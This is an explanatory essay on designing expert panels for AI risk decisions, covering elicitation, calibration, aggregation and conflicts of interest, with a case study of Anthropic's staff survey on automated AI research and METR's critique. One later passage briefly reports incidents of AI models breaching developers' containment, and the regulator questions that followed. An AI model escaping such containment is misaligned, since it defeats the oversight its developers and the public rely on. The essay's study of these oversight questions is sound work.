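# Expert panels for AI governance decisions: design, incentives and honest reporting

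## What an expert panel contributes to a decision about AI

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a decision-maker (a government, an international body or a company) consults before acting. In AI governance, the decision-maker usually asks how dangerous a system is, then chooses whether to release it, restrict it or wait. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting panel members to state their beliefs, usually as probabilities.

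Several kinds of expert panel now inform decisions about AI. Laws create statutory panels, such as the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. Intergovernmental panels, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, report to many states at once, so they are rarely closely involved in any single decision. AI companies also consult people they choose, sometimes their own employees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has surveyed its staff about what a new model can do. Research panels answer to the academics or institutes that recruit them, and a decision-maker may later use their published numbers without having had any say in the questions.

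### Why tests and records are not enough

A regulator worried about a disastrous AI incident has very few past cases to count, whereas life insurers can do without a panel because they have tables of deaths among large numbers of similar people. If one release in 25 led to a disaster, a regulator that watched ten comparable releases would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on the method behind a large American reactor study, describes phenomena so rare or so severe that nobody can yet resolve the questions about them, which leaves the people who have studied them as the best source available.

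Each new AI model also differs from the ones before it, so earlier models are only roughly comparable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the uncertainty about AI to the way developers build it. An aircraft designer works from a blueprint in which every part has a function, whereas an AI developer fits billions of adjustable variables to data and gets a system whose internal logic nobody specified and nobody can fully read. Researchers outside the company often can't inspect those variables.

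Testing helps regulators, but it measures only part of what they need to know. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to an estimate of risk. A model may solve hard hacking exercises in a laboratory, but the damage it does in the world also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and by what route. Even working out what AI can do now takes judgement. At the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic and social policy, Baret, Révai and colleagues found plenty of benchmarks, but most covered narrow tasks and nobody had combined them into measures of broad abilities that policy-makers could use. So the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in tests written for people.

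An expert panel combines test scores, past incidents and knowledge of how people behave, and presents the result in a form that a decision-maker can use.

### Five numbers, and what they mean

Suppose a regulator can delay the release of a new AI model. It fears an incident that would cost $1 billion within a year of release. A delay would prevent the incident and cost $100 million. The regulator asks five experts how probable the incident is if the release goes ahead, and they report 2%, 4%, 5%, 15% and 40%. In real cases, a delay may only postpone the harm and nobody knows the costs this exactly, but in this simplified case the decision depends only on the five estimates.

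The highest estimate is twenty times the lowest. In *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992) treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects an event given the information that person has. They deny that there is a true probability for an expert to find. Their example is a serious accident at a particular nuclear plant in the coming year, which might happen because a worker turns the wrong dial or an amateur pilot crashes into the building. The possible outcomes are not equally likely, as the faces of a die are, and nobody has run the same plant through the same year a thousand times to see how often an accident occurs.

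Such a belief can be measured with a choice between bets. Suppose a weather forecaster can win $100 either if it rains tomorrow or if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red. A forecaster who prefers the urn when half the balls are red must think rain is less than 50% likely. The forecaster's probability of rain is the share of red balls at which they have no preference between the two bets. If an expert on the invented panel has no preference when four balls in a hundred are red, the expert's probability is 4%.

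Experts' probability judgements cannot be arbitrary. M. Granger Morgan points out in the 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that they must obey the laws of probability, and that with enough evidence on identical repeated events they should converge on the observed frequency. Under the laws of probability, an expert who gives a 4% chance to a billion-dollar incident cannot give a 3% chance to an incident of any size.

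Only a long run of forecasts can show whether an expert's beliefs are any good. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated expert gives a 30% probability, about 30% happen. Winkler and colleagues report that professional forecasters in Chicago were almost perfectly calibrated over 17,514 forecasts of rain.

Calibration alone is a fairly weak test of a forecaster, though. The Brier score also reflects how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. A second forecaster says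 60% on five days, three of them wet, and 0% on the other five, all dry. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.12, because the forecasts partly distinguish wet days from dry ones.

On the invented panel, if the model is released and the year passes without incident, the expert who said 2% scores 0.0004 and the one who said 40% scores 0.16. But a year without incident was the more likely outcome even if 40% was a reasonable estimate, so one release provides almost no evidence about who judged better.

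The sensible starting assumption for a regulator is that the members of an AI panel are surer than they should be. The review by Winkler and colleagues found a lot of overconfidence outside weather forecasting, where forecasters have a repetitive task, excellent information, quick feedback and rewards for doing well. A panel on AI releases has few of these advantages. In one study, Roger Cooke asked ten space scientists for ranges that should have contained the true answer nine times in ten. Of 80 ranges, 35 missed it, when good calibration would have produced about eight misses. Morgan finds the same tendency across 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions. Not all experts are overconfident, however. In another of Cooke's studies, three of four specialists in how airborne material settles were well calibrated.

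### From belief to action

Each expert uses the evidence to form a belief, which is a probability, and then states a probability, called the report. The report is honest if it equals the belief. Somebody combines the reports into an aggregate, and a decision rule turns the aggregate into an action.

The evidence a panel receives may be skewed before its experts form any beliefs, because the model's developer will have run many of the tests and may share only the reassuring results. Experts who see all the results can still misread them. Morgan singles out two habits: judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, and adjusting too little from an initial number. For example, an expert who has just spent a month investigating a cyberattack may estimate a probability of 15%, while a colleague with the same test results estimates 5%.

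Experts convey their beliefs less accurately when they answer in words instead of numbers. Members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisory board once put numbers to the word "likely". The lowest probability that they would call "likely" varied among them by four orders of magnitude.

An expert can also lie at this step. Experts may have a stake in the decision, meaning anything they gain or lose from it apart from payment by the panel. Suppose the expert who reports 2% believes 10% and owns shares in the developer. If the expert reports 2% to get the model released, that is manipulation, which means misreporting in order to change the decision. The size of a manipulation is the gap between the action the regulator takes and the action it would have taken had the reports been honest. If the regulator would have released the model anyway, the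 size is zero, however much the report differs from the expert's belief.

A lie and a mistake can look the same to an outsider. Winkler and colleagues describe a study in which nine physicians examined 1,531 patients and gave probabilities of pneumonia that were much too high. The physicians may have overlooked the symptoms that were missing and relied on the ones they saw, or their estimates may have been high because missing an illness is worse than diagnosing one that isn't there, and the estimates are consistent with both explanations.

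Somebody then has to combine the reports, and the method can matter as much as the experts do. In the 1980s two teams estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the utilities, covered 56 of them. Both relied on expert judgement and had essentially the same data, yet their results differed significantly. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), a guide from the NRC's staff, cites a later review that attributed the difference mainly to how each team had combined its experts' judgements. This can happen without anyone cheating, but staff who have seen the five reports, and know which method gives the 40% less weight, can choose the answer through their choice of method.

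A decision rule typically contains a threshold, the value of the panel's aggregate at which the action changes. Below it the regulator releases the model, and above it the regulator delays. An honest regulator can set the threshold badly by misjudging the consequences of releasing or delaying, but a dishonest one can wait for the aggregate and then move the threshold to get the decision it wants. This is a good reason to compare the aggregate with tolerance levels that the regulator has defined beforehand, as Touzet and colleagues suggest.

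The decision-maker may still not act on the panel's conclusions. The NRC's staff could not predict what weight, if any, a licensing board would give to an expert elicitation about a nuclear waste site. Kotra and colleagues warn applicants that a sound process does not guarantee that anyone will accept its conclusions.

### Delphi, the reactor studies and Morgan's warning

Formal methods for eliciting expert judgment are much older than the current concern about AI. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a paper on environmental health, counts the Delphi method among the first. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, to consult experts through repeated anonymous questionnaires instead of a meeting. In an early application, experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American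 munitions production by a given amount, a forecast that was almost impossible to check.

It took the nuclear safety field more than one attempt to develop a form of expert elicitation that regulators could defend in public. In 1975 the NRC completed its first study of the probabilities and consequences of severe reactor accidents, which a review committee criticised in 1978. During the 1980s the NRC redid the work for five plants in a study known as NUREG-1150, and the first draft also drew criticism. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere, presents the final procedure as a response to both rounds of criticism. The first elicitation had drawn mainly on in-house experts and members of the project team. For the second, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*,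 count about 1,000 probability distributions from about 40 experts at universities, consulting firms and national laboratories.

The NRC set up seven panels of three to ten experts. Specialists in decision analysis trained them, partly with almanac questions that had known answers, so that the experts could see their own overconfidence. The experts heard presentations on each issue and then had one to four months to do their own analysis. When they met again, they discussed their methods but did not share their numbers, because the NRC feared that people would unknowingly shift their estimates towards the group's. Each expert then gave probabilities in a private session, usually with two staff members. The staff averaged the judgements with equal weights, and each expert checked the write-up of their own judgements.

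Peer reviewers liked this version much better. Their approval is stronger evidence that the procedure was careful and easy to inspect than that the numbers were right, since there were hardly any severe accidents to compare them with. The NRC's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* still recommends the approach for new technologies with little operating experience, and a new AI model fits that description.

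Success of this kind can lead to overuse. When the US Department of Energy planned its investigation of Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a site for nuclear waste, the NRC's staff objected that the plan relied too heavily on elicitation in place of measurements and analysis. Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the best-known version of this warning, which is that elicitation is neither a cheap nor an easy alternative to research. It should build on the best research available, and decision-makers should use it only when they will still not know enough by the time they have to decide. The invented regulator should get a decisive test result if that would take three weeks, but if the test would take two years and the release is next month, five careful judgements are worth having.

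Morgan adds a condition that is harder for AI panels to meet, which is that some people must actually be able to predict the thing in question. Many experts know a subject well but can't say what will happen next, and Morgan's doubts grow as the outcome depends less on physics and more on what people do, as a billion-dollar AI incident heavily does. A security researcher may know exactly what the model could do for an attacker but have no special skill at predicting whether any attacker will use it that way.

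## Turning the decision into questions experts can answer

If a regulator asks five experts "Is this model safe?", each will probably interpret the question differently. One may be thinking of bad medical advice and another of help for hackers. The question also combines a forecast with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and that judgement is the regulator's job, not the panel's.

It is easier to start from the decision and work backwards to the questions. In the invented case, the $100 million delay is worth its price if the $1 billion incident is more than 10% likely, since 10% of $1 billion is $100 million. So the questions should help the regulator find out whether the probability is above or below 10%. The regulator can check each draft question by imagining the highest and lowest plausible answers. If it would do the same thing after either answer, it should drop the question.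 For example, hardly any answer to "When will AI outperform people at every job?" would settle whether to release this model next month.

### Rewriting the question

"Will the model cause a serious incident?" is a better draft because an incident either happens or doesn't, but each expert still has to guess what "serious" means. The regulator's calculations concern a loss of $1 billion, so the question should include that figure and the kind of incident the regulator fears, such as a cyberattack.

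The question also needs a deadline, because the answer can change greatly with the date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI specialists and other forecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event does happen, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%, and by 2031 at 25%. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. An expert given no deadline could therefore honestly answer 62%, 31% or 16%. The question should cover one year because the regulator's costs do.

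Then there is the comparison case. If the question is about attacks that use this particular model, the probability under a delay is close to zero by definition, and the regulator never learns that attackers might simply use a rival's model. The question should therefore cover attacks with substantial help from any AI model, and the experts should answer it twice, once for release and once for delay. Suppose an expert says 5% for release and 3% for delay. The delay then removes two percentage points of risk, worth $20 million, which is a fifth of what it costs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws a related distinction between the "marginal" risk that its models add to everyone else's and the "absolute" risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. (The simplified case keeps the assumption that a delay removes the whole risk.)

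Finally, the question needs a method of resolution, which means criteria fixed in advance for establishing whether the event happened. LEAP's forecasters gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order didn't count, because the company had already released both models. Without the word "initial", forecasters could have argued over whether it did. But somebody interested in government control of AI would want to know about such an order, so a decision-maker should test the wording against some near misses before sending the question to the panel.

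After these changes, the regulator's question might look like this:

> Suppose the regulator, knowing only what it knows today, allows the release on 1 March. What is the probability that, within the following twelve months, attackers with substantial help from an AI model begin a cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion in direct losses? A committee named in advance will judge this from insurers' and governments' figures published up to eighteen months after the period ends. Please give any percentage, including fractions of 1%. Then answer again, supposing the regulator delays the release by a year.

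The question still has weaknesses. "Substantial help" needs examples, and victims may hide their losses. This version is much longer than "Is this model safe?", but any disagreement among five experts who answer it will at least be about the same thing.

### Sixteen employees and an entry-level researcher

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to what a model can do, the company had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This threshold is called AI R&D-4. The worry is that AI doing AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's methods of assessing risk no longer keep up.

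Tests could barely show any more whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document released with the model, reports a score of 0.61 on a set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model had reached it. In another test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold (software that gives the model tools and organises its work). Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. So the company based its judgement primarily on a survey of its own staff.

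Anthropic had done something similar three months earlier, when it surveyed 18 of Claude Opus 4.5's heaviest users inside the company (*System Card*, 2025). None of them thought the model could do the whole job. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic chose 16 technical staff and deliberately included people who weren't heavy users, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It admitted, however, that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well.

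The staff had to say whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It published the result that 0 of 16 believed the model could meet the threshold, and in its risk report it rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low".

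Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and published the first answers along with the final count. It had set no cut-off in advance. It had said only that it would expect many yes answers, across most or all of its technical areas, for a model that had really crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether five out of sixteen counts as "many".

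The survey also made little difference to Anthropic's immediate safeguards. Crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that was already in place and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had decided to publish such a case whatever the survey found. The answers mattered much more to the risk report, where the "very low" judgment depended on them.

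### METR's review

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, examined this part of the risk report and published its findings in May 2026 as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's most damaging point is that, on the question that mattered most, the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to tick the same box as somebody who thought it was 49%. If all sixteen had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16.

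The invented panel shows how bad this would be for a regulator. Its members' reports run from 2% to 40%, and all five would tick "under 50%". The regulator's decision turns on 10%, so the survey would throw away exactly the information it needs. (Counting how many experts fall on each side of a line has problems of its own, even when the line is in the right place.)

METR also objected to the survey's framing, though it considered this a minor issue and didn't think it improper to mention the survey's purpose. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the company's next level of safeguards, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees who read this would know which answer the company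 expected and what a different answer might lead to. Nobody gave a second group of staff a neutral version, so we can't tell how many answers the wording changed, if any.

The follow-up was flawed even if nobody felt pressured, because Anthropic checked only the five people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose two of them had thought the threshold was easier to meet than it was, and two of the other eleven had thought it was harder. The follow-up would catch only the first two mistakes, so the count would move towards "no" even if everybody was honest. Asking all sixteen to explain their answers would have fixed this with little extra work. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and rated this issue minor too.

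One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among the sixteen who didn't believe the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. The correction changes the count by only one, but it matters because the whole claim was that nobody disagreed.

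Even a perfect survey would not have captured the whole risk, because the event in the question, though precise, was narrower than the danger it stood for. METR points out that AI could carry out all the experiments and engineering while people still chose the direction of research, and progress might speed up enormously without any model replacing a researcher outright. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields; METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

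For future surveys, METR recommends:

- an option close to "very low", such as under 1%, or a free choice of percentage;
- more respondents, with a description of what access each had to the model and for how long;
- neutral wording, without talk of ruling things out or of capabilities nobody expects;
- other evidence alongside the survey, such as spending on AI research and trends in how efficiently developers turn computing power into better models.

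The recommendation to collect other evidence may be the most important, because METR's earlier randomised trials with software developers led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work. If METR is right, better answer boxes will improve the answers only to a limited extent.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. Its own tests persuaded it, as did the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The survey was therefore weak even though the conclusion looked correct. This is a common problem, because the conclusion can make the method look better than it was. METR's independence was also limited. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing,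 and METR wants to end that right in future.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded to METR mainly by agreeing to make corrections. METR updated its review, expecting the company to make the unanswered question clear and to describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest" again, as the survey had. METR dropped those two complaints and kept the rest, including the one about the 50% option.

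By the summer Anthropic was also arguing from other evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, compares the model with the more capable Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This is a sensible way to avoid asking the same hard question about every release, but it makes each later judgement depend on the earlier one. In August the company published a new risk report, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. That is closer to what METR had wanted to know, because it concerns acceleration and not only full replacement.

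A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating for automated research as still "low" (the February report said "very low") but held with less confidence, because the best task-based tests could no longer distinguish levels of capability. Outside review was also less certain to continue. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

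### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

The regulator is asking about two futures, one with a release and one with a delay. Each calls for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if somebody takes a stated action or a stated scenario occurs. The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts then estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

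| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the catastrophe figures as a roughly fivefold increase. This fits 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, although both probabilities are tiny.

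The figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths, because the slow and rapid worlds may differ in many ways besides the speed of AI. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer rivalry between states and weaker regulation, and these could cause harm by themselves. Causation could also run the other way if an early disaster led governments to stop AI development and so produced a slow world. The experts did attribute part of the gap to speed itself, because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But LEAP's forecasts can't separate that part from the rest, and the institute says only that the scenarios help to "partially identify" the added risk.

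The regulator can fall into the same trap, and in its case the trap can reverse the answer. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are hazardous. A hazardous model leads to an incident 20% of the time if the regulator releases it and 10% of the time if it delays. The figures for the other 800 are 1% and 0.5%, so a delay halves the risk for every model. Suppose also that the regulator has good confidential tests, and delays 180 of the hazardous models and 80 of the others. The 260 delayed models lead to about 18 incidents, or 7%, while the 740 released ones lead to about 11, or 1.5%.

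An honest expert who hasn't seen the tests should estimate a 7% chance of an incident "if the regulator delays" and a 1.5% chance if it allows release. Delay looks almost five times as dangerous as release because news of a delay is evidence that the model failed its tests. The rewritten question therefore includes the phrase "knowing only what it knows today". The regulator could make the point even clearer by telling experts to imagine it deciding by coin toss, and by showing them the test results.

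LEAP's scenarios are also much too broad for this regulator. Delaying one model by a year won't move the world from rapid progress to slow progress, so the regulator can't use the fivefold difference to estimate the difference between the two answers on the questionnaire. And most of the catastrophe forecasts can't be checked for decades.

### When a single number is too little

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues against asking for a single probability because it mixes up randomness and ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you have evidence for only one star among the six sides, which gives 1/6, and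 the three unseen sides could all have stars, which would give 4/6.

Lohn proposes describing an expert's position with three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn's technical name for C is "Belief", but "support" is less easy to confuse with an expert's own probability. Then:

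- support = C
- plausibility = C + I
- probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can both say 5% and mean different things. One might assign 0.05 to the evidence for an incident, 0.95 to the evidence against it and 0 to what they don't know. This expert knows the subject thoroughly and finds an incident implausible. The other might assign 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, which makes the plausibility of an incident 81%. Lohn applies this to an earlier study in which one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Both groups could have had the same support for catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim they did, because nobody asked them. Lohn proposes to keep asking for probabilities and to add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

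These are good questions and easy to ask, but the regulator will find it harder to act on the answers. Lohn works through a case with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The result depends on what the rest of each expert's confidence means and on how the analyst combines the two judgments. If the rest is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the conflict between the experts is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what remains, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

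| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Support | Plausibility | With a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% | Release |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% | Unclear |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% | Delay |

Both rules also assume that the experts bring independent evidence, but panel members who have read the same test results don't. Lohn recommends a different method for that case, and accepts that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. Lohn's main aim is to describe risk better, but a regulator who accepts that aim may still need something to compare with 10%. That could be a probability or a stated rule such as "delay if plausibility is above 10%". A rule based on plausibility would delay almost any new kind of model, since ignorance alone would raise plausibility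 above 10%, while a rule based on support would release almost all of them. The choice between these rules depends on how cautious the regulator wants to be, and the regulator should make it before seeing the experts' answers.

Ranges are most useful when the regulator has a third option, such as running another test first. Suppose two experts both say 5%. The first has worked with the model for months, and no further test would change that estimate. The second says a three-week test would move the estimate to either 30% or 1%. The second expert's current 5% then implies about a 14% chance of the bad result. If the regulator releases the model without the test, the expected loss is $50 million on both experts' estimates. If the second expert is right and the regulator runs the test, it will pay $100 million for a delay after a bad result and face an expected loss of $10 million after a good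 one, which averages about $22 million. The test is therefore worth up to $28 million on the second expert's view and nothing on the first's.

The regulator should ask each expert for a probability, and then how far a particular piece of new evidence could move it. Asking only for a range is too vague, because one expert will give the limits of what is conceivable and another will give a modest margin around a best guess.

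## Choosing the members and handling conflicts of interest

Answering the regulator's question about a billion-dollar cyberattack takes knowledge from several professions. People who test models can estimate whether this one would be much use to a competent attacker. Analysts who track criminal groups know more about whether any group would use it on a large target, and insurers know how often such an attack costs more than $1 billion. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 20% and 40%, each given the ones before it, the chance of the incident is 4%.

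Five model testers would know a lot about the 50% but would have to guess the rest, probably from the same few public reports. The regulator should therefore list the steps that lead to the harm and find at least one expert on each. It might also add a generalist forecaster, who is skilled at judging probabilities rather than in any one subject.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) took a similar approach to recruiting for the panel under the EU's AI Act. It required applicants to have expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as evaluating models, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and measuring computing power. The list covers what models can do and how they might fail more thoroughly than how criminals choose targets and what attacks cost.

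### Why sixty members are little better than ten

Adding members helps only if they make different mistakes. Call an expert's error the gap between their probability and the one that a careful person with all the relevant evidence would give. Suppose every expert's error has variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the average of n reports is then

[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

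The n terms of s² come from the experts' own errors, and the n(n − 1) terms of r s² come from the overlap between each expert and every other. As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. The table gives the share of one member's variance that remains in the average.

| Correlation between errors | 5 members | 10 members | 60 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
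| 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from ten members to sixty reduces the variance of its average error only from 37% to 31% of a single member's, and no number of members gets it below 30%. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 do better. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the correlation for a real AI panel is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero when the members have read the same papers and the same test results from the same developer.

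This limits the value of METR's recommendation that Anthropic survey more people. More respondents would have reduced the effect of individual misreadings of the question, but not of any optimism or gap in knowledge that the staff shared because they all worked for Anthropic.

Shared errors are also hard to notice. The expected variance among the members' reports is s²(1 − r), so the more correlated their errors are, the more the experts seem to agree. If the five experts in the invented example had all said 4% or 5%, the regulator should have asked whether they had relied on the same document.

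A large panel can cover more subjects and has more people to do the work. But a regulator with money for ten more experts should look for people with different evidence before adding more of the kind it already has.

### Who sits on the EU's panel

The AI Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed all 60 for renewable two-year terms.

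Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. The European Commission's list of members includes people from all 27 EU countries but nobody from Liechtenstein. Eleven members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum.

While the Commission was choosing the panel's members, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, complained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national governments had forced these quotas on it. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply somebody ready to deal with the most advanced AI. Quotas may make governments trust the panel more, but they do less to reduce correlated errors, because experts from different countries who have read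 the same papers can easily make the same mistake.

Members must be independent of AI providers, which means that during their term they can't work for one or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes an earlier, stricter Commission draft that barred "financial or other interests" in a provider. The final regulation doesn't contain that ban, so owning shares doesn't automatically disqualify anyone.

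Members do have to declare such interests, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The form covers jobs, consultancy and research funding over the past five years, the interests of spouses, children and parents, and any holding above €10,000 in one company. The Commission can then reject the applicant, accept them, or accept them but keep them out of certain discussions and votes. The shareholder on the invented panel could therefore apply to join the EU's panel. If their shares were worth €9,000, they could answer "no" to the question about investments, though the last question covers anything else that might undermine their independence. Former employees of AI companies can also join. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

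### What the EU's panel can do, and who gets paid for it

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or act on it, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model. A member in charge of a task can also ask the Commission to get information from a company if at least 20 members agree, but the AI Office can refuse.

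The Commission pays members only when it has appointed them to a task that the AI Office requested. They can start work on an alert whenever they like, but that work is unpaid.

These rules remove an obvious reason to misreport, because members don't work for the companies they judge and their pay doesn't depend on their answer. But the rules give members little reason to look for dangers. A member who suspects one has to investigate in their own time and persuade 30 colleagues, and the AI Office may then close the alert. Any of the other 59 members could do the work instead, so it is tempting to wait for one of them. Members who feel strongly will probably go ahead anyway, so alerts may come mostly from people who were already worried.

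The Commission also keeps some influence over members it has declared independent. Under *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), members may not take instructions from anyone. But the AI Office chooses which tasks are paid, and the Commission decides who works on them and whose term it renews. A member who wants a second term might hesitate to warn about a model that the AI Office considers safe. Half a year is too short to tell whether this happens.

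So far the panel has mostly helped the AI Office ask questions. On 9 October 2026, four months after its appointment, it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed to the questions the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment and explain whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. This work is useful, but it isn't yet the kind of judgement the invented regulator needs from its five experts.

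### The UN's panel and its donors

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, of whom no more than two share a nationality. After more than 2,600 people applied, the Secretary-General drew up a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members from it in February 2026. The panel writes reports for all governments and has no power over any company.

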